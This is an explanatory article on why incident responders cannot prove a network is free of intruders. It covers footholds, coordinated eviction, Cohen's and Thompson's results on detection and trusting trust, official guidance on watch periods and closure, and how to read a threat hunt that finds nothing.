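# Declaring a network clean when the absence of intruders cannot be proven

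## What does it mean to call a network clean, and why can it not be proven?

Incident response is the work that follows a break-in to a computer network. Responders, who may be the organisation's own staff or a hired firm, work out what the intruder did, remove the intruder's access and return the network to normal use. At some point one of them has to declare the network clean, which means claiming that no intruder remains in it. People act on that declaration by reconnecting systems, ending paid round-the-clock monitoring and telling customers or a regulator that the incident is over. But the network is too large to search completely, and a skilled intruder may have taken trouble to stay hidden.

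### What an intruder leaves behind

Suppose a company has 300 laptops and servers. A directory server holds the accounts and controls which systems each one can log in to. Email and shared files are in a cloud tenant, the company's private section of a provider's service. An intruder tricks an employee into giving up a password. Over the next few weeks, the intruder installs a remote-control program on a laptop, adds an account to the directory server that is named to look like a backup service, copies a key that opens the cloud tenant, and changes a setting so that copies of the finance director's mail go to an outside address.

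Each of these is a foothold, meaning anything that lets an intruder act in a network or return to it. Only the program on the laptop is malicious software, which responders call an implant. The account and the mail setting are ordinary features being misused. The copied key is no longer in the network, but a system there still accepts it.

Persistence is how a foothold survives reboots, password changes and clean-up. The implant restarts whenever the laptop does. The added account has its own password, so it still works after the tricked employee changes theirs.

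Eviction is the coordinated removal of an intruder's footholds and access. *Evict*, part of a catalogue of defensive techniques from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, divides the work into removing credentials, objects such as files, and running processes. Coordination matters because what is left behind can restore what was removed. In *Computer Viruses*, the computer scientist Fred Cohen (1987) described this problem for infected programs: if the system keeps running during the removal, a newly disinfected program can be infected again, with "the potential for infinite tail chasing". If the company's responders delete the implant on Monday and disable the false account on Thursday, the intruder has three days to use the account to plant something new.

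Defenders learn about all this from telemetry, the logs and sensor records of what happened on machines and networks. Dwell time is how long an intruder goes unnoticed. *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the yearly report of Google's incident response firm, Mandiant, puts the global median at 14 days for 2025, up from 11. That figure covers only intrusions that somebody eventually found, so it leaves out any that remain undetected, even if they have lasted for years.

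### Three statements that pass for one

"The network is clean" can mean that defenders see no intruder activity, that they have removed every foothold they know of, or that no foothold remains. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

The claim that no activity has been seen is about the observers rather than the network. To establish it, someone must have read the telemetry from named sources over a stated period. A lack of alarms is not enough, because traces may sit in a log nobody opened. The claim is easy to make on a badly instrumented network, since a company that records nothing will see no activity even if an intruder is present. How much a quiet month is worth as evidence depends on the detection probability, the chance that the checks would have revealed a foothold if one had survived.

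To establish that the known footholds are removed, responders must check every foothold on the investigation's list to confirm that its removal took effect. Logins to the false account must fail, the copied key must no longer work, and the implant must be gone from the laptop's memory as well as its disk. Xakep's *Китайская группировка Fire Ant использует маршрутизаторы Cisco для шпионажа* (2026), a Russian security magazine article, reports that a backdoor used by the espionage group Fire Ant kept running in memory after its file had gone from the disk. A responder who looked only for the file would have wrongly marked the backdoor as removed. If it had then sat idle, the responder could have truthfully reported seeing no activity while a known foothold remained.

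To establish that no foothold remains, investigators need a complete list of the places where one could be and a reliable check of each. A foothold can remain even after they have removed everything they found. Suppose the company's responders found the implant, the account and the mail setting, but never learned that the intruder had copied the cloud key. They would have nothing to observe until somebody used that key. Footholds can go unused for long periods. Xakep also reports that some of the group's tools had been on victims' systems since 2025 and were used again in the 2026 attacks.

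None of the three rules out a later intrusion. An intruder with no foothold left can return through the same unrepaired flaw, or by tricking a different employee, and will already know the layout of the network. Some intruders also resist eviction. The same espionage group kept operating through attempts to eradicate it and adapted to them as they happened, according to the security firm Sygnia, quoted in *China-linked group Fire Ant exploits VMware and F5 flaws since early 2025* (Paganini, 2025).

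The opposite mistake is to close the entry point while the intruder is still inside. In April 2026 the American and British cybersecurity agencies published an analysis of FIRESTARTER, an implant on Cisco firewalls. It survives patching, reboots and firmware upgrades, according to the blog post *FIRESTARTER and the Detection Gap CISA Just Made Official* (2026). Installing the patch therefore closes one way in but may not remove an intruder who is already there.

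### Why "no foothold remains" resists proof

One obstacle is an incomplete inventory. Few organisations could list every machine, account and key they own, and an intruder can add more. MITRE's *Infiltrating Defenses* (2024) describes how intruders in MITRE's own network created virtual machines (computers simulated in software that share one physical server) and ran them out of sight of the central management console. Even a thorough check of every machine on the console's list would have missed them. The example company has more ordinary gaps, such as a test server left in place after its project ended or a contractor's account that nobody closed.

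Stolen credentials are a separate problem. When an intruder logs in with an employee's password, the system records a login by that employee. Odd hours or an odd location may give the intruder away, but a patient one can keep to office hours. Cohen encountered the same problem with viruses. They use the same system services as legitimate programs, so detecting them by behaviour first requires someone to define legitimate use.

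A responder who examines a machine from inside relies on that machine's own software to list its running programs and open connections. An intruder who controls the machine can control what that software reports, so the examination may show whatever the intruder wants the responder to see.

Logs of past activity may be missing or altered, which limits how much they can help with this. Companies delete old logs to save space, and some equipment never kept useful ones. Mandiant (2026) links the recent rise in dwell times to intruders who persist in edge devices (the routers and firewalls at a network's border), which typically lack standard telemetry. An intruder with enough control of a device can also stop it from logging activity or alter its existing logs.

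### Fire Ant, August 2026

A current case shows most of these obstacles together. According to CybersecAsia's *China-linked cyber espionage group shifts focus to another brand of routers* (2026), Sygnia published on 30 August 2026 its findings on Fire Ant, the group whose tools lay idle between 2025 and 2026. Fire Ant had taken over Cisco routers, Linux machines used for management, and the servers that authenticate administrators of network equipment.

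The intruders suppressed the router logs and telemetry that defenders use to reconstruct an attack. The Hacker News' *China-Linked Fire Ant Hijacks Cisco Routers to Steal Credentials* (2026) adds that they hid their tunnel, a private channel through the router, from administrators who inspected the device. Neither the logs nor direct inspection therefore gave a complete picture. The intruders also controlled the authentication servers, where an organisation would look to find out who had logged in, and could harvest credentials as people used them. Greig's *China's 'Fire Ant' campaign used compromised Cisco routers as platform* (2026) reports that this blurred the line between legitimate accounts and malicious activity.

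The intruders were discovered because the tunnel was running and neither the router's configuration nor its change history could account for it. Asaf Perlman, Sygnia's director of incident response, told Cybersecurity Dive that the evidence available to administrators "might no longer be reliable". He advises keeping authentication records and network telemetry outside the devices they describe. Sygnia also recommends comparing evidence from memory, disks, network traffic, authentication and configuration for discrepancies, according to Mynavi News' *シスコ製ルータを侵害してLinux管理ホストを攻撃、中国の脅威グループか* (2026), a Japanese report.

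This is good advice. A contradiction between two records is strong evidence that something is wrong, but agreement is weaker evidence that all is well. The records would also agree if the intruder had altered both, or had never touched anything that either covers. Sygnia did not discover how Fire Ant first got into the router, so even a victim that removed everything Sygnia found would not know whether the intruder could return.

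The public accounts all rest on one firm's investigation of victims it does not name. But Cisco describes the same central effect in its guidance on a different campaign against its firewalls, in which intruders suppressed log messages in a way that does not show up in the device's visible configuration.

### Cohen's argument that no perfect detector exists

The obstacles so far are practical, and better tools might remove them. However, Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, argued by contradiction that no program can decide, for every program, whether it is a virus. He defined a virus as a program that can infect other programs by modifying them to include a copy of itself, possibly a changed one.

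1. Suppose that a perfect detector exists. Call it D. Given any program, D always returns the right answer, "virus" or "not a virus".
2. Since D is itself a program, someone can write another program, CV, that contains D and runs it on CV.
3. Write CV so that it infects other programs if D returns "not a virus", and does nothing harmful if D returns "virus".
4. If D returns "virus", CV infects nothing, so it is not a virus and D was wrong. If D returns "not a virus", CV goes on to infect, so it is a virus and D was wrong again.

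Whichever answer D gives about CV is false, so no detector can be right about every program. The argument has the same structure as Alan Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Cohen extends the result from a program's appearance to its behaviour, because whether a given input will trigger the harmful part is again a question about what the input contains.

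This argument rules out only a detector that never errs in either direction. A scanner that flagged every program would miss no virus but would be useless, and real scanners produce some false alarms and miss some viruses. Cohen pointed out that for any particular virus, some check can catch it. His sample virus marked infected files with 1234567 in the first line, so a scanner could refuse to run any file that began that way. An attacker who knew about the scanner could then evade it by changing the mark to 123456.

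Responders still face that trade-off. An indicator of compromise is a specific trace of a known intrusion, such as a file name or a server address, and it works only until the intruder changes it. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, lists two file names as possible signs of FIRESTARTER and calls them "somewhat brittle". The general attitude is that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless", as Evans (2017) writes in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*.

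Responders can often avoid the undecidable question of whether an arbitrary file is malicious by checking whether it is identical to the file the manufacturer shipped, which a computer can do in moments. They can also erase a machine without deciding anything about what was on it.

Cohen's theorem therefore matters less for network clean-up than it first appears to, because practical obstacles would prevent a proof even if the theorem were false. A perfect virus detector would not detect a copied key, because a key is not a program, and it would not find a machine missing from the inventory.

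### Thompson's compiler

In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson (1984) argued against a different hope, that careful reading of a program's source code would show it to be safe. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler translates it into a binary, which the machine runs. The compiler is itself a program that somebody had to compile, and Thompson built a three-stage example on this circularity.

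He began with a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code. Such a program can contain any amount of extra material and print that too.

The next stage shows how a compiler's binary can hold information that has disappeared from its source. The example is in C, which uses short codes for unprintable characters. To add a code for the vertical tab, the programmer first writes into the compiler's source that the code stands for character number 11, then compiles and installs the result. After that, the source can define the code in terms of itself, and the number 11 no longer has to appear there. Each compiler binary passes the number on to the next one it compiles.

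Then he combined the two. He altered the compiler so that, when it compiled the login program, it added a second password that he knew. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he also made the compiler recognise when it was compiling its own source and insert both alterations. He compiled this version once, installed the binary and deleted the alterations from the source. After that, compiling the compiler and the login program still produced a compromised system, even though their source contained no trace of the alterations.

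The obvious clean-up, rebuilding everything from inspected source, puts this foothold back. In *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*, Russ Cox (2023) ran Thompson's original code, 99 lines plus a 20-line script, on a simulated 1970s Unix system. He rebuilt the compiler and the login program from clean sources and could still log in as the administrator with the secret password.

Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects a user from untrusted code. He also warned that such tampering gets harder to detect in lower layers, and thought it nearly impossible to find in microcode, the instructions built into the processor. He did not show that every kind of check must fail. In Cox's run, the unaltered compiler took up 10,724 bytes and the altered one 12,918, so anyone with an unaltered copy could see the difference. Accounts differ on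 whether the group at Bell Labs on whom Thompson tried the compiler noticed the attack. Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, writes that they never detected it. Cox, after reviewing the many retellings, concludes that they did notice the compiler growing each time it compiled itself, and eventually got a clean one. Thompson recalled in 2023 that they broke the attack without finding out what it was. In both Cox's and Thompson's accounts, the weak spot was a side effect that Thompson had not intended.

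Wheeler gives a systematic way to check a suspect compiler, A, using an unrelated compiler, T. The tester first confirms that A reproduces itself exactly when it compiles its own source, then compiles that source with T. The resulting binary will differ from A because T translates differently, but it will behave as A does if the source accurately describes A. The tester then uses this binary to compile the same source again, and the output should match A exactly. Compiler A takes no part in these last two compilations, so it cannot tamper with them. A match shows that A's binary contains nothing that is not in its source, while a mismatch means that A contains something hidden or that one of the assumptions failed.

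Wheeler first demonstrated the check on a small C compiler. His dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010), adds a formal proof and applies the check to four compilers, including the large industrial compiler GCC and a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler.

This result holds only if T and the machine that runs it don't carry a matching backdoor, and the copies of A and its source come from somewhere reliable. Cox states the result more cautiously: if the outputs match, either both compilers are clean or both have the same backdoor, and the second is much less likely when they have independent origins. The source may still contain malicious code in plain view, and somebody has to read the source to find it.

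### What can be established about one machine

A responder with a suspect laptop can also gain certainty by accepting some assumptions. The responder can erase the disk and reinstall everything from trusted media, such as an installation disc kept away from the network. This removes implants from the disk whether or not the responder has found them. For firmware, the software built into a device, the responder can instead compute a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the firmware changes, and compare it with the one the manufacturer publishes.

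Either procedure can justify a strong local statement: this disk held only the vendor's software when we finished, or this firmware is the version the vendor released. Each moves the doubt somewhere else:

- The source has to be sound. A matching hash shows that the file is the one the vendor released, and if someone had tampered with the vendor's own build, the compromised file would match perfectly. Wheeler warns against fetching old software over the internet without independent verification, and suggests using several hash algorithms in case one is broken.
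- Something other than the suspect machine has to do the checking. A router that computes its own fingerprint is once more answering questions about itself. Wheeler likewise says not to let a suspect system make the copies by which it will be judged.
- The hardware has to be sound. Reinstalling the disk leaves untouched whatever lies beneath it, which is where Thompson thought detection would be hardest.

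These assumptions are often reasonable. A company robbed by a common criminal can accept them with little worry, but one that Fire Ant has breached might prefer to replace the hardware.

Extending the local result to the whole network is harder than repeating it 300 times. If machines are rebuilt one at a time, the rebuilt ones share a network with those not yet rebuilt. They also need their data restored, and if the intruder arrived before the last good backup was made, that backup may contain the intruder's changes. Cohen noted that a virus could be removed without identifying it by deleting every file written after a certain date, but that against a virus with a long waiting period "even backups would have to be discarded". In the example company, restoring the directory server from last month's backup could bring back the false account. The copied key would still open the cloud tenant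 from outside, even after every laptop had been rebuilt.

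## What do responders check, and how long do they watch, before they close an incident?

Responders cannot prove that no foothold remains, so they close an incident by following a procedure. They work out how far the intruder got, remove the intruder's access in one coordinated action and verify each task. Then they report the remaining risk to the organisation's leaders, reconnect the network and watch it before closing the incident. Published guidance describes the removal in detail but is vague about when to stop watching.

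### Finding the full extent before acting

*Clear and Hold*, an article by a remediation lead at the security firm Symantec, describes bad timing as the most common mistake, particularly starting the removal of an intruder before preparing for it. Responders usually want to delete an implant as soon as they find it, but early action removes only the footholds they already know about and warns the intruder, who may then become destructive, hide deeper in the network or leave new backdoors.

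Suppose the responders at the example company delete the remote-control program on the day they find it. The intruder loses the connection to that laptop, realises someone is looking, and uses the false backup account to create another account that the responders don't know about.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gives the same warning in its *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024), written for civilian federal agencies. CISA notes that intruders often have several backdoors and can get back into cleaned areas if the removal is badly coordinated. It also advises against uploading malware samples to public analysis services or emailing the users of compromised machines, because either could alert the intruder.

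Mandiant investigated BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that espionage groups install on network appliances and on servers that manage virtual machines. In one victim's network, the intruder installed a copy on an internal server after the victim had begun its investigation. The timing alone doesn't prove that the investigation prompted the installation, but a list of footholds drawn up on the first day would have missed that copy.

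Waiting is also risky, because the intruder can go on stealing data. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes technical standards for the American government. Its *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) warns that when responders deliberately let an attacker continue in a monitored decoy environment, the delay can be dangerous, because the attacker could gain more access or compromise other systems.

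Quietly watching an intruder before acting makes most sense against a patient spy. In criminal attacks, one group often breaks in and hands access to another, which carries out the extortion. Mandiant found that the median time between the break-in and the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. It advises defenders to treat even routine malware alerts as urgent. A company that planned to spend three weeks mapping such an intrusion might lose its files within the first week.

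Responders also need to decide when they know enough to act. CISA's playbooks list the conditions for ending the analysis, which include having determined the scope of the incident and identified the intruder's methods of persistence. But responders can't confirm that they have met these conditions, because they may have missed a method without knowing it. They can see when further searching stops turning up anything new, but this is useful only if they searched widely. NIST tells responders to look beyond the systems known to be targets, because a superficial search may let the incident continue indefinitely elsewhere. If large gaps remain before the removal starts, *Clear and Hold* recommends telling the organisation.

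### Removing access, then checking each task

The Symantec paper favours removing the intruder's connections, credentials and tools in one coordinated step, preferably at an hour when the intruder is usually inactive. Some organisations have to spread the removal over a longer period. This gives the intruder more time to get around it, so these organisations depend more on detecting the intruder's next move.

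The American government's response to the SolarWinds intrusions is a well-documented example. Intruders whom the government identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service had added malicious code to Orion, a network-monitoring product made by SolarWinds, and used it to enter government agencies and private companies. In May 2021, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* for federal agencies with evidence that the intruders had gone on to exploit their networks. CISA prescribed a fixed order of steps and expected the work to keep a network off the internet for three to five days.

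Before reconnecting, an agency had to answer five questions, which amount to the following:

1. Has the agency completed every task on every applicable system and account?
2. Has it cut off any machine on which the work is unfinished?
3. Has it installed the critical and high-priority patches on machines that lacked them, especially rebuilt ones?
4. Has it added better monitoring of its cloud services to its central system for security logs?
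5. Can it monitor its most powerful cloud accounts, including those that software uses?

An agency that can answer yes to all five has finished its planned work and can see more of its cloud services than before. This is good evidence that it removed the footholds it knew about, but it is not evidence that it knew about all of them. CISA describes every step as necessary for full eviction, but that does not mean the steps are sufficient.

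Some tasks do remove footholds that nobody has found. The agency's instructions include resetting the passwords of all directory accounts and revoking all existing cloud tokens, the temporary passes that keep users logged in. The example company's responders never learned that the intruder had copied a cloud key. That key still works if they replace only the credentials they know were stolen, but it stops working if they replace every key in the tenant. To do that, they need a complete list of the company's keys, which is usually easier to get than a list of what the intruder took.

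Responders can also test whether their tools would detect an intruder. *Clear and Hold* suggests placing copies of a harmless file in different parts of the network, setting the security tools to look for its hash, and confirming that they find every copy. If the example company plants 40 copies and its tools find 34, the responders have found six places where the tools fail to detect the file. Finding all 40 would show only that the tools can detect a file with a known hash, not that they would detect an unfamiliar implant or a false account.

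CISA recommends a harder test, in which agencies with advanced security teams copy the intruder's techniques to see whether the new defences detect or block them. It also recommends that agencies consider an independent test or review. Copying the intruder gives a better estimate of the detection probability than planting files does, but it tests only the techniques that the investigation uncovered.

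### Reporting the remaining risk and reconnecting

Residual risk is the risk that remains, and that someone accepts, after all the planned steps are done. Under the 2021 guidance, responders give their senior leaders lists of completed and remaining actions and an assessment of the residual risk. Agencies then send the same information to CISA.

A useful report for the example company would be specific. It might state that responders have rebuilt 296 of the 300 machines and disconnected the other four, that the border router kept no logs before June, and that nobody has established whether the intruder copied any keys. An executive can act on those facts, for instance by paying to replace the router or all the keys. A rating such as "residual risk: low" would help the executive much less.

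The network can then go back online. CISA writes that this decision "depends on senior leadership's confidence in the actions taken", and it sets no required level of confidence or test for an agency to pass. There is a reasonable argument for leaving the decision to leaders, because they know how disconnection is harming their agency and an outside body does not. But leaders can be fully confident in the actions taken and still be wrong about whether a foothold remains, and after several days offline they will want to be confident.

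CISA was modest about what the guidance could achieve. In *CISA Releases Eviction Guidance to Help Organizations Remove Russian State-Sponsored Threats*, Eric Goldstein, then a senior official at the agency, said the guidance was meant to "reduce the likelihood that a threat actor retains a foothold".

After reconnecting, agencies were to spend 60 days bringing their administrator accounts under control. This included giving administrators dedicated computers, limiting which of them could log in remotely, and making their highest privileges expire after a set time. The work was partly meant to establish a baseline, a record of what administrators normally do. CISA writes that analysing behaviour against such a baseline "is often the only avenue" for detecting an intruder who uses real accounts and ordinary tools. Agencies were to start the next steps before this work was finished, so they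 would have spent the first weeks of the watch without a complete baseline, while administrators' habits were still changing.

### What responders look for during the watch

The watch period is the time after eviction during which responders monitor the network more closely for signs of a surviving or returning intruder. They usually look for several kinds of activity, because each kind would reveal a different mistake by the intruder:

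- Old indicators of compromise from the original intrusion. Searching for these is cheap, but it catches only an intruder who comes back with the same tools.
- New persistence. An intruder who has lost most of their footholds may try to replace them, so responders look for new accounts, scheduled tasks, programs that start with the machine, and mail-forwarding settings.
- Attempts to use credentials that responders have reset. The old password no longer works, but a failed login with it may show that someone still has it. Employees who forget their new passwords and programs with the old ones stored also produce failed logins, so these alarms are noisy. An account with no remaining legitimate use gives a much clearer signal.
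- Unusual administrator activity, such as a login from an ordinary employee's laptop or a change to who can read the finance director's mail.
- Outbound connections. Many implants contact a server outside the network to ask for instructions, which responders call beaconing. A directory server that suddenly connects to an unfamiliar address deserves immediate attention.
- Gaps in the logs. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) recommends an alert whenever a system unexpectedly stops sending logs, since an intruder may have switched them off.

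All of these depend on the intruder doing something, so the copied cloud key would not trigger any of them while unused. If responders see no intruder activity during the watch, that is evidence that no foothold remains only to the extent that a surviving foothold would have caused visible activity in that time.

An organisation also shouldn't rely on its own alarms alone. In the investigations Mandiant carried out in 2025, the victim detected the intrusion first in 52% of cases, an outside party told the victim in 34%, and the attacker did so in the remaining 14%. During a watch period, someone should therefore be reading the mailbox where a bank, a supplier or the police would send a warning.

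### How long they watch

Official guidance gives many time limits, but most of them don't cover how long to watch before closing an incident. For example, the French national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, uses "remediation" to mean taking back control of a compromised system. ANSSI (2025) writes that remediation affects systems for weeks or months after a major incident. That is how long the whole job takes, and an organisation that used it as a watch period would be misreading it.

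| Source | Time stated | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| CISA, eviction guidance | 3–5 days | Time disconnected from the internet |
| CISA, eviction guidance | 60 days | Bringing administrator accounts under control |
| CISA, eviction guidance | 16 July 2021, or 90 days after discovering further intruder activity | Deadline for completing the required phases |
| CISA, eviction guidance | "hours, days, and weeks" | Watching after reconnection |
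| CISA, playbooks | "adequate time" | Making sure that systems are clear of persistence |
| CISA, playbooks | 7 days after resolution, unless CISA directs otherwise | Sending CISA a post-incident update |
| NIST | None | Watching after recovery |
| ANSSI | "several weeks or even months" | Effects of remediation on systems |

Only the phrase "hours, days, and weeks" describes a watch after reconnection, and CISA gives no end date. CISA had good reason to recommend watching longer than usual, because these particular intruders had shown extreme patience, but it left the agencies to decide how much patience to expect.

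How long responders watch should depend partly on how rarely a dormant implant contacts its server. Mandiant recovered a copy of the BRICKSTORM backdoor with a built-in timer that kept it from contacting its server until a fixed date months in the future. The intruder had installed this copy after the victim's investigation began. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of intruders' techniques, lists the delay among the backdoor's ways of avoiding detection.

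Suppose the example company reconnects on 1 March and monitors outbound connections until the end of April, but an implant is set to stay dormant until 1 July. Monitoring would not detect the implant even if it continued through May, so the extra month of silence would provide no evidence about whether the implant is there. A thorough examination of the server's disk and memory might find it on any day. Against such an implant, the company would do better to spend its money examining more servers than monitoring the same traffic for longer.

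Missing logs also limit what responders can check. Mandiant reports that intruders in cases involving BRICKSTORM went unnoticed for an average of 393 days, while organisations commonly keep logs for 90 days. A company that discovered such an intrusion on day 393 would have no logs from the first 303 days, so it could not see how the intruder got in or what footholds they created early on. When responders cannot establish the full extent of an intrusion, their cleanup is likely to miss more, which justifies a longer watch afterwards.

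Keeping old logs also lets a company look for missed activity after the watch ends. Six months later, investigators elsewhere may find the same intruder in another network and publish a new indicator. The company can then search its logs for that indicator and discover activity it overlooked, but if it deleted them after 90 days, it can check only recent activity. Keeping logs for two years also costs much less than paying analysts to watch them around the clock for that long, so it makes sense to keep the logs well after the close watch has ended.

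Companies can also look at dwell times when deciding how long to watch. The global median of 14 days may suggest too short a watch because it combines very different intrusions. In ransomware cases, the attackers told the victim 44% of the time because they wanted to be paid, but an intruder who has survived an eviction has every reason to stay quiet. Mandiant gives a median of 122 days both for espionage and for cases in which North Korean IT workers had obtained jobs at the victim organisations.

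For a company that spies have targeted, 122 days is the better starting point, but it is only the median time to discovery. If surviving intruders were no easier to find than the ones in Mandiant's cases, a 122-day watch would miss about half of them. Closer monitoring after an eviction should speed up discovery, but the responders have already missed any foothold that survives, and the intruder now knows that people are looking. Nobody has published figures showing which effect is larger.

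The dwell-time figures also come only from Mandiant's own investigations and leave out intrusions that nobody has found. Responders can therefore use them to tell that a watch period is too short, but not to confirm that it is long enough.

A sensible plan would have no single end date. Responders could watch closely until administrators' behaviour has settled and enough time has passed for the slowest known implant to make contact, then reduce staffing but keep the alarms and logs. They should also write down in advance what would reopen the case. The company could then stop paying for a full response team without claiming that the danger had passed.

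### What official guidance counts as the end

In its 2025 recommendations on incident response, which replaced its older handbook, NIST advises organisations to declare the end of recovery "based on criteria", but it does not supply the criteria or specify how long to keep watching. Its only recommendation under that heading is to write a report on the incident, the response and the lessons learned.

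Other parts of the document come closer to a test. NIST says an organisation should check a restored system for indicators of compromise and fix the root cause of the incident before putting the system back into use. If a highly sophisticated intruder's methods are not fully known, the organisation may need to replace the hardware of every compromised system. This advice is sound for individual machines, but it does not help an organisation decide when to stop looking for other compromised ones.

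NIST may be right not to set one rule for both a dental practice and a defence ministry. But each organisation should write its criteria for closing an incident into its response plan beforehand, because if it waits until an incident is under way, it will choose them when it most wants to finish.

The playbooks have explicit conditions for moving from one stage to the next. Containment is successful when there are "no new signs of compromise". After removing the intruder, an agency continues monitoring and can begin recovery if it detects no new activity. If it detects any, it returns to the analysis and works out the scope again. This return is the best feature of the design, because new activity is a sign that the original scope was wrong.

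An agency can meet these conditions because it failed to look, for instance if it has no sensors on half of its servers. CISA does tell agencies to find and fix their blind spots, but only after recovery, when the agency has already relied on the absence of new signs. A better rule would require the agency to state at each stage which systems it checked, for what, and over which dates.

CISA's *Eviction Strategies Tool* is a newer tool that helps responders plan an intruder's removal. A responder enters a description of what the intruder did, or code numbers from MITRE's catalogue, and the tool returns a list of countermeasures from a database of more than 100 entries. Each entry has fields for the intended outcome, preparation, risks, procedure, related countermeasures and references. The entries have no separate field for a test of success, and CISA's description of the tool includes no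 recommended watch period.

The resulting plan can only be as complete as the description the responder enters. If nobody has noticed the mail-forwarding setting, the responder will not describe it, and the plan may not address it. CISA does not warrant that the database is complete or effective, and users assume all the risks.

ANSSI's operational guide (2023) has a chapter on ending remediation, with separate parts on how to define the exit conditions, when to leave, and the risk of standing down too early. The guide defines remediation as taking back control. An organisation can show that it has done this for its accounts, its backups and its directory server, even though it can't show that nothing is hidden in them.

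### Who declares the incident over

An American civilian agency that has used the playbooks for an incident must send CISA a completed checklist and a report. CISA can then close its ticket, ask for more work, request logs and other technical evidence, or recommend outside help. This outside review is a valuable safeguard because CISA doesn't bear the consequences of the agency staying offline.

But CISA overstates what its validation can show. It writes that validation assures agencies that they "have fully eradicated an incident or vulnerability", although the process starts from documents that the agency itself has filled in. One item on the checklist is to allow adequate time to make sure that all systems are clear. The form has a space beside it for the date of completion, which could be two days or two months later. CISA could ask for the logs and judge for itself, which would give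 it much stronger evidence of what the agency had checked. Even then, it could confirm only that the agency had done the work, which doesn't prove that the intruder is gone.

At a private company, executives usually decide when to close an incident, often on the advice of a hired response firm. They are the right people to accept a risk on the company's behalf, but they also have strong reasons to want the incident to end.

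Downtime is often the greatest pressure to close an incident. ANSSI's 2023 talk *Il faut réinventer la remédiation* ("Remediation must be reinvented") describes how a hospital in Dax, in south-western France, recovered after an attack encrypted its systems in February 2021. The hospital needed ten days to recover a trusted core of systems and two to three months to bring its backups back into use. After six months, most functions were working again but were still fragile. A hospital in that position can't easily wait another four months to see whether an intruder reappears.

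*Clear and Hold* notes that boards push for speed from the beginning, so it recommends rehearsing these decisions with executives before any incident. CISA's *Remediating Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* (2021) asked leaders to weigh the expense of remediation and several days offline against the long-term risk of leaving the intruder in place. Leaders are likely to give the expense too much weight because it is immediate and visible, while the theft they would be preventing may never happen.

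Disclosure duties can also affect the decision to close an incident. Mandiant warns that an organisation that cannot prove how far an intruder got may have to assume the worst and disclose it. That risk is a good reason to keep better logs, but it may also tempt executives to settle on a narrow account of the intrusion and close the case before anyone finds evidence against it.

A response firm paid by the day earns more from a long watch, and one paid a fixed fee earns more from a short one. Either could lose business if it calls the network clean and the intruder reappears, so a careful firm will prefer to write that it observed no further activity. The client may then tell its customers that the network is clean, although the firm never said so.

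Having people sign only for what they know can limit the confusion. The responders can sign a statement of the tasks they completed, the systems they checked and the dates they monitored the network. An executive can sign separately to accept the residual risk and approve reconnecting the network. Neither would have to certify that no foothold remains.

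## What does a threat hunt that finds nothing show?

During a watch period, responders rely largely on automatic alarms, which cover only the activity that somebody thought to write an alarm for. In a threat hunt, people search for intruders that the alarms may have missed. A company might commission one after an eviction, to look for footholds the responders missed, or at any time as a precaution. If the hunters find nothing, their report will say something like "we found no evidence of malicious activity". They might write that whether they could see nearly the whole network or very little of it.

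### How a hunt works

Hunters start with a hypothesis, a specific guess about something an intruder would do in this network. For example, they might guess that an intruder with an administrator's password will log in from an ordinary employee's machine. They can test this because logins leave records, whereas "There is an intruder somewhere" is too vague to show them where to look. The hunters then work out which telemetry would contain those records and write a query to find the ones that match. Finally they triage the results, going through them to decide which have an innocent explanation.

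Suppose the example company has evicted its intruder and wants to test this hypothesis. Of its 300 machines, 240 are laptops and 60 are servers. A hunter searches the company's central log store for every login to an administrator account from a machine that doesn't belong to an administrator. The query returns 52 logins over 90 days. The backup software made 41 of them, and a technician who kept borrowing a colleague's desk made nine. The last two came from a test server that nobody recognised, and the hunter spent a day finding the engineer who had set it up and could explain them. The hunter reports that the search found nothing.

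However, only the servers send their login records to the central store. Each laptop also has its own administrator account and checks that account's password without contacting the directory server. An intruder who used those accounts to move from one laptop to another would leave records only on the laptops. The query would return the same 52 logins whether or not this had happened, so the result is no evidence about the laptops. It is decent evidence that nobody logged in to the servers in this way during those 90 days.

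The hunter can't tell from the result that some laptops sent no records, because a laptop that sends none adds nothing to the list, just like a laptop with nothing to report. The hunter has to count the machines that sent records and compare the total with the inventory. Here the count would be 60 out of 300. That check takes a few minutes, and a hunt report without it is hard to interpret. The hunter could then collect whatever records survive on the laptops themselves.

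### Known traces and unusual behaviour

In the quickest hunts, analysts search for indicators of compromise, such as the hash of a known implant. A match would be nearly conclusive evidence of an intrusion, but finding no match is much weaker evidence that the network is clean.

In 2023, CISA tested a large civilian agency with a red team, a group of authorised testers who attack a network as a real intruder would. It published the results the following year. The team avoided reusing file names and hashes, especially for implants that it wanted to last. A defender who found one of these implants and searched the rest of the network for its hash would probably have found no others, and might have concluded that there were none.

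Hunters can instead search for behaviour that an intruder would find hard to avoid, whatever tools they use. For example, an intruder with a stolen password has to log in with it, and may do so at hours when its owner never works. To recognise this, hunters need a record of the owner's usual hours. They will also get more false positives, or harmless activity that looks suspicious, because employees travel, work late and borrow desks.

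CISA recommends that defenders list the behaviour that is normal on their network and examine everything else. It argues that listing what is known to be bad mostly produces "an unmanageable amount of noise". This is good advice if the network's owners have already recorded what is normal. If they haven't, CISA's approach will produce noise too, at least at first, because the defenders will keep finding unusual but legitimate activity.

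Behavioural searches also need detailed logs. On some of the civilian agency's servers, the command log recorded each program's name but not its location on the disk. The red team ran programs under the names of legitimate ones, so no query on that log could have told them apart.

### A hunt at a critical infrastructure organisation

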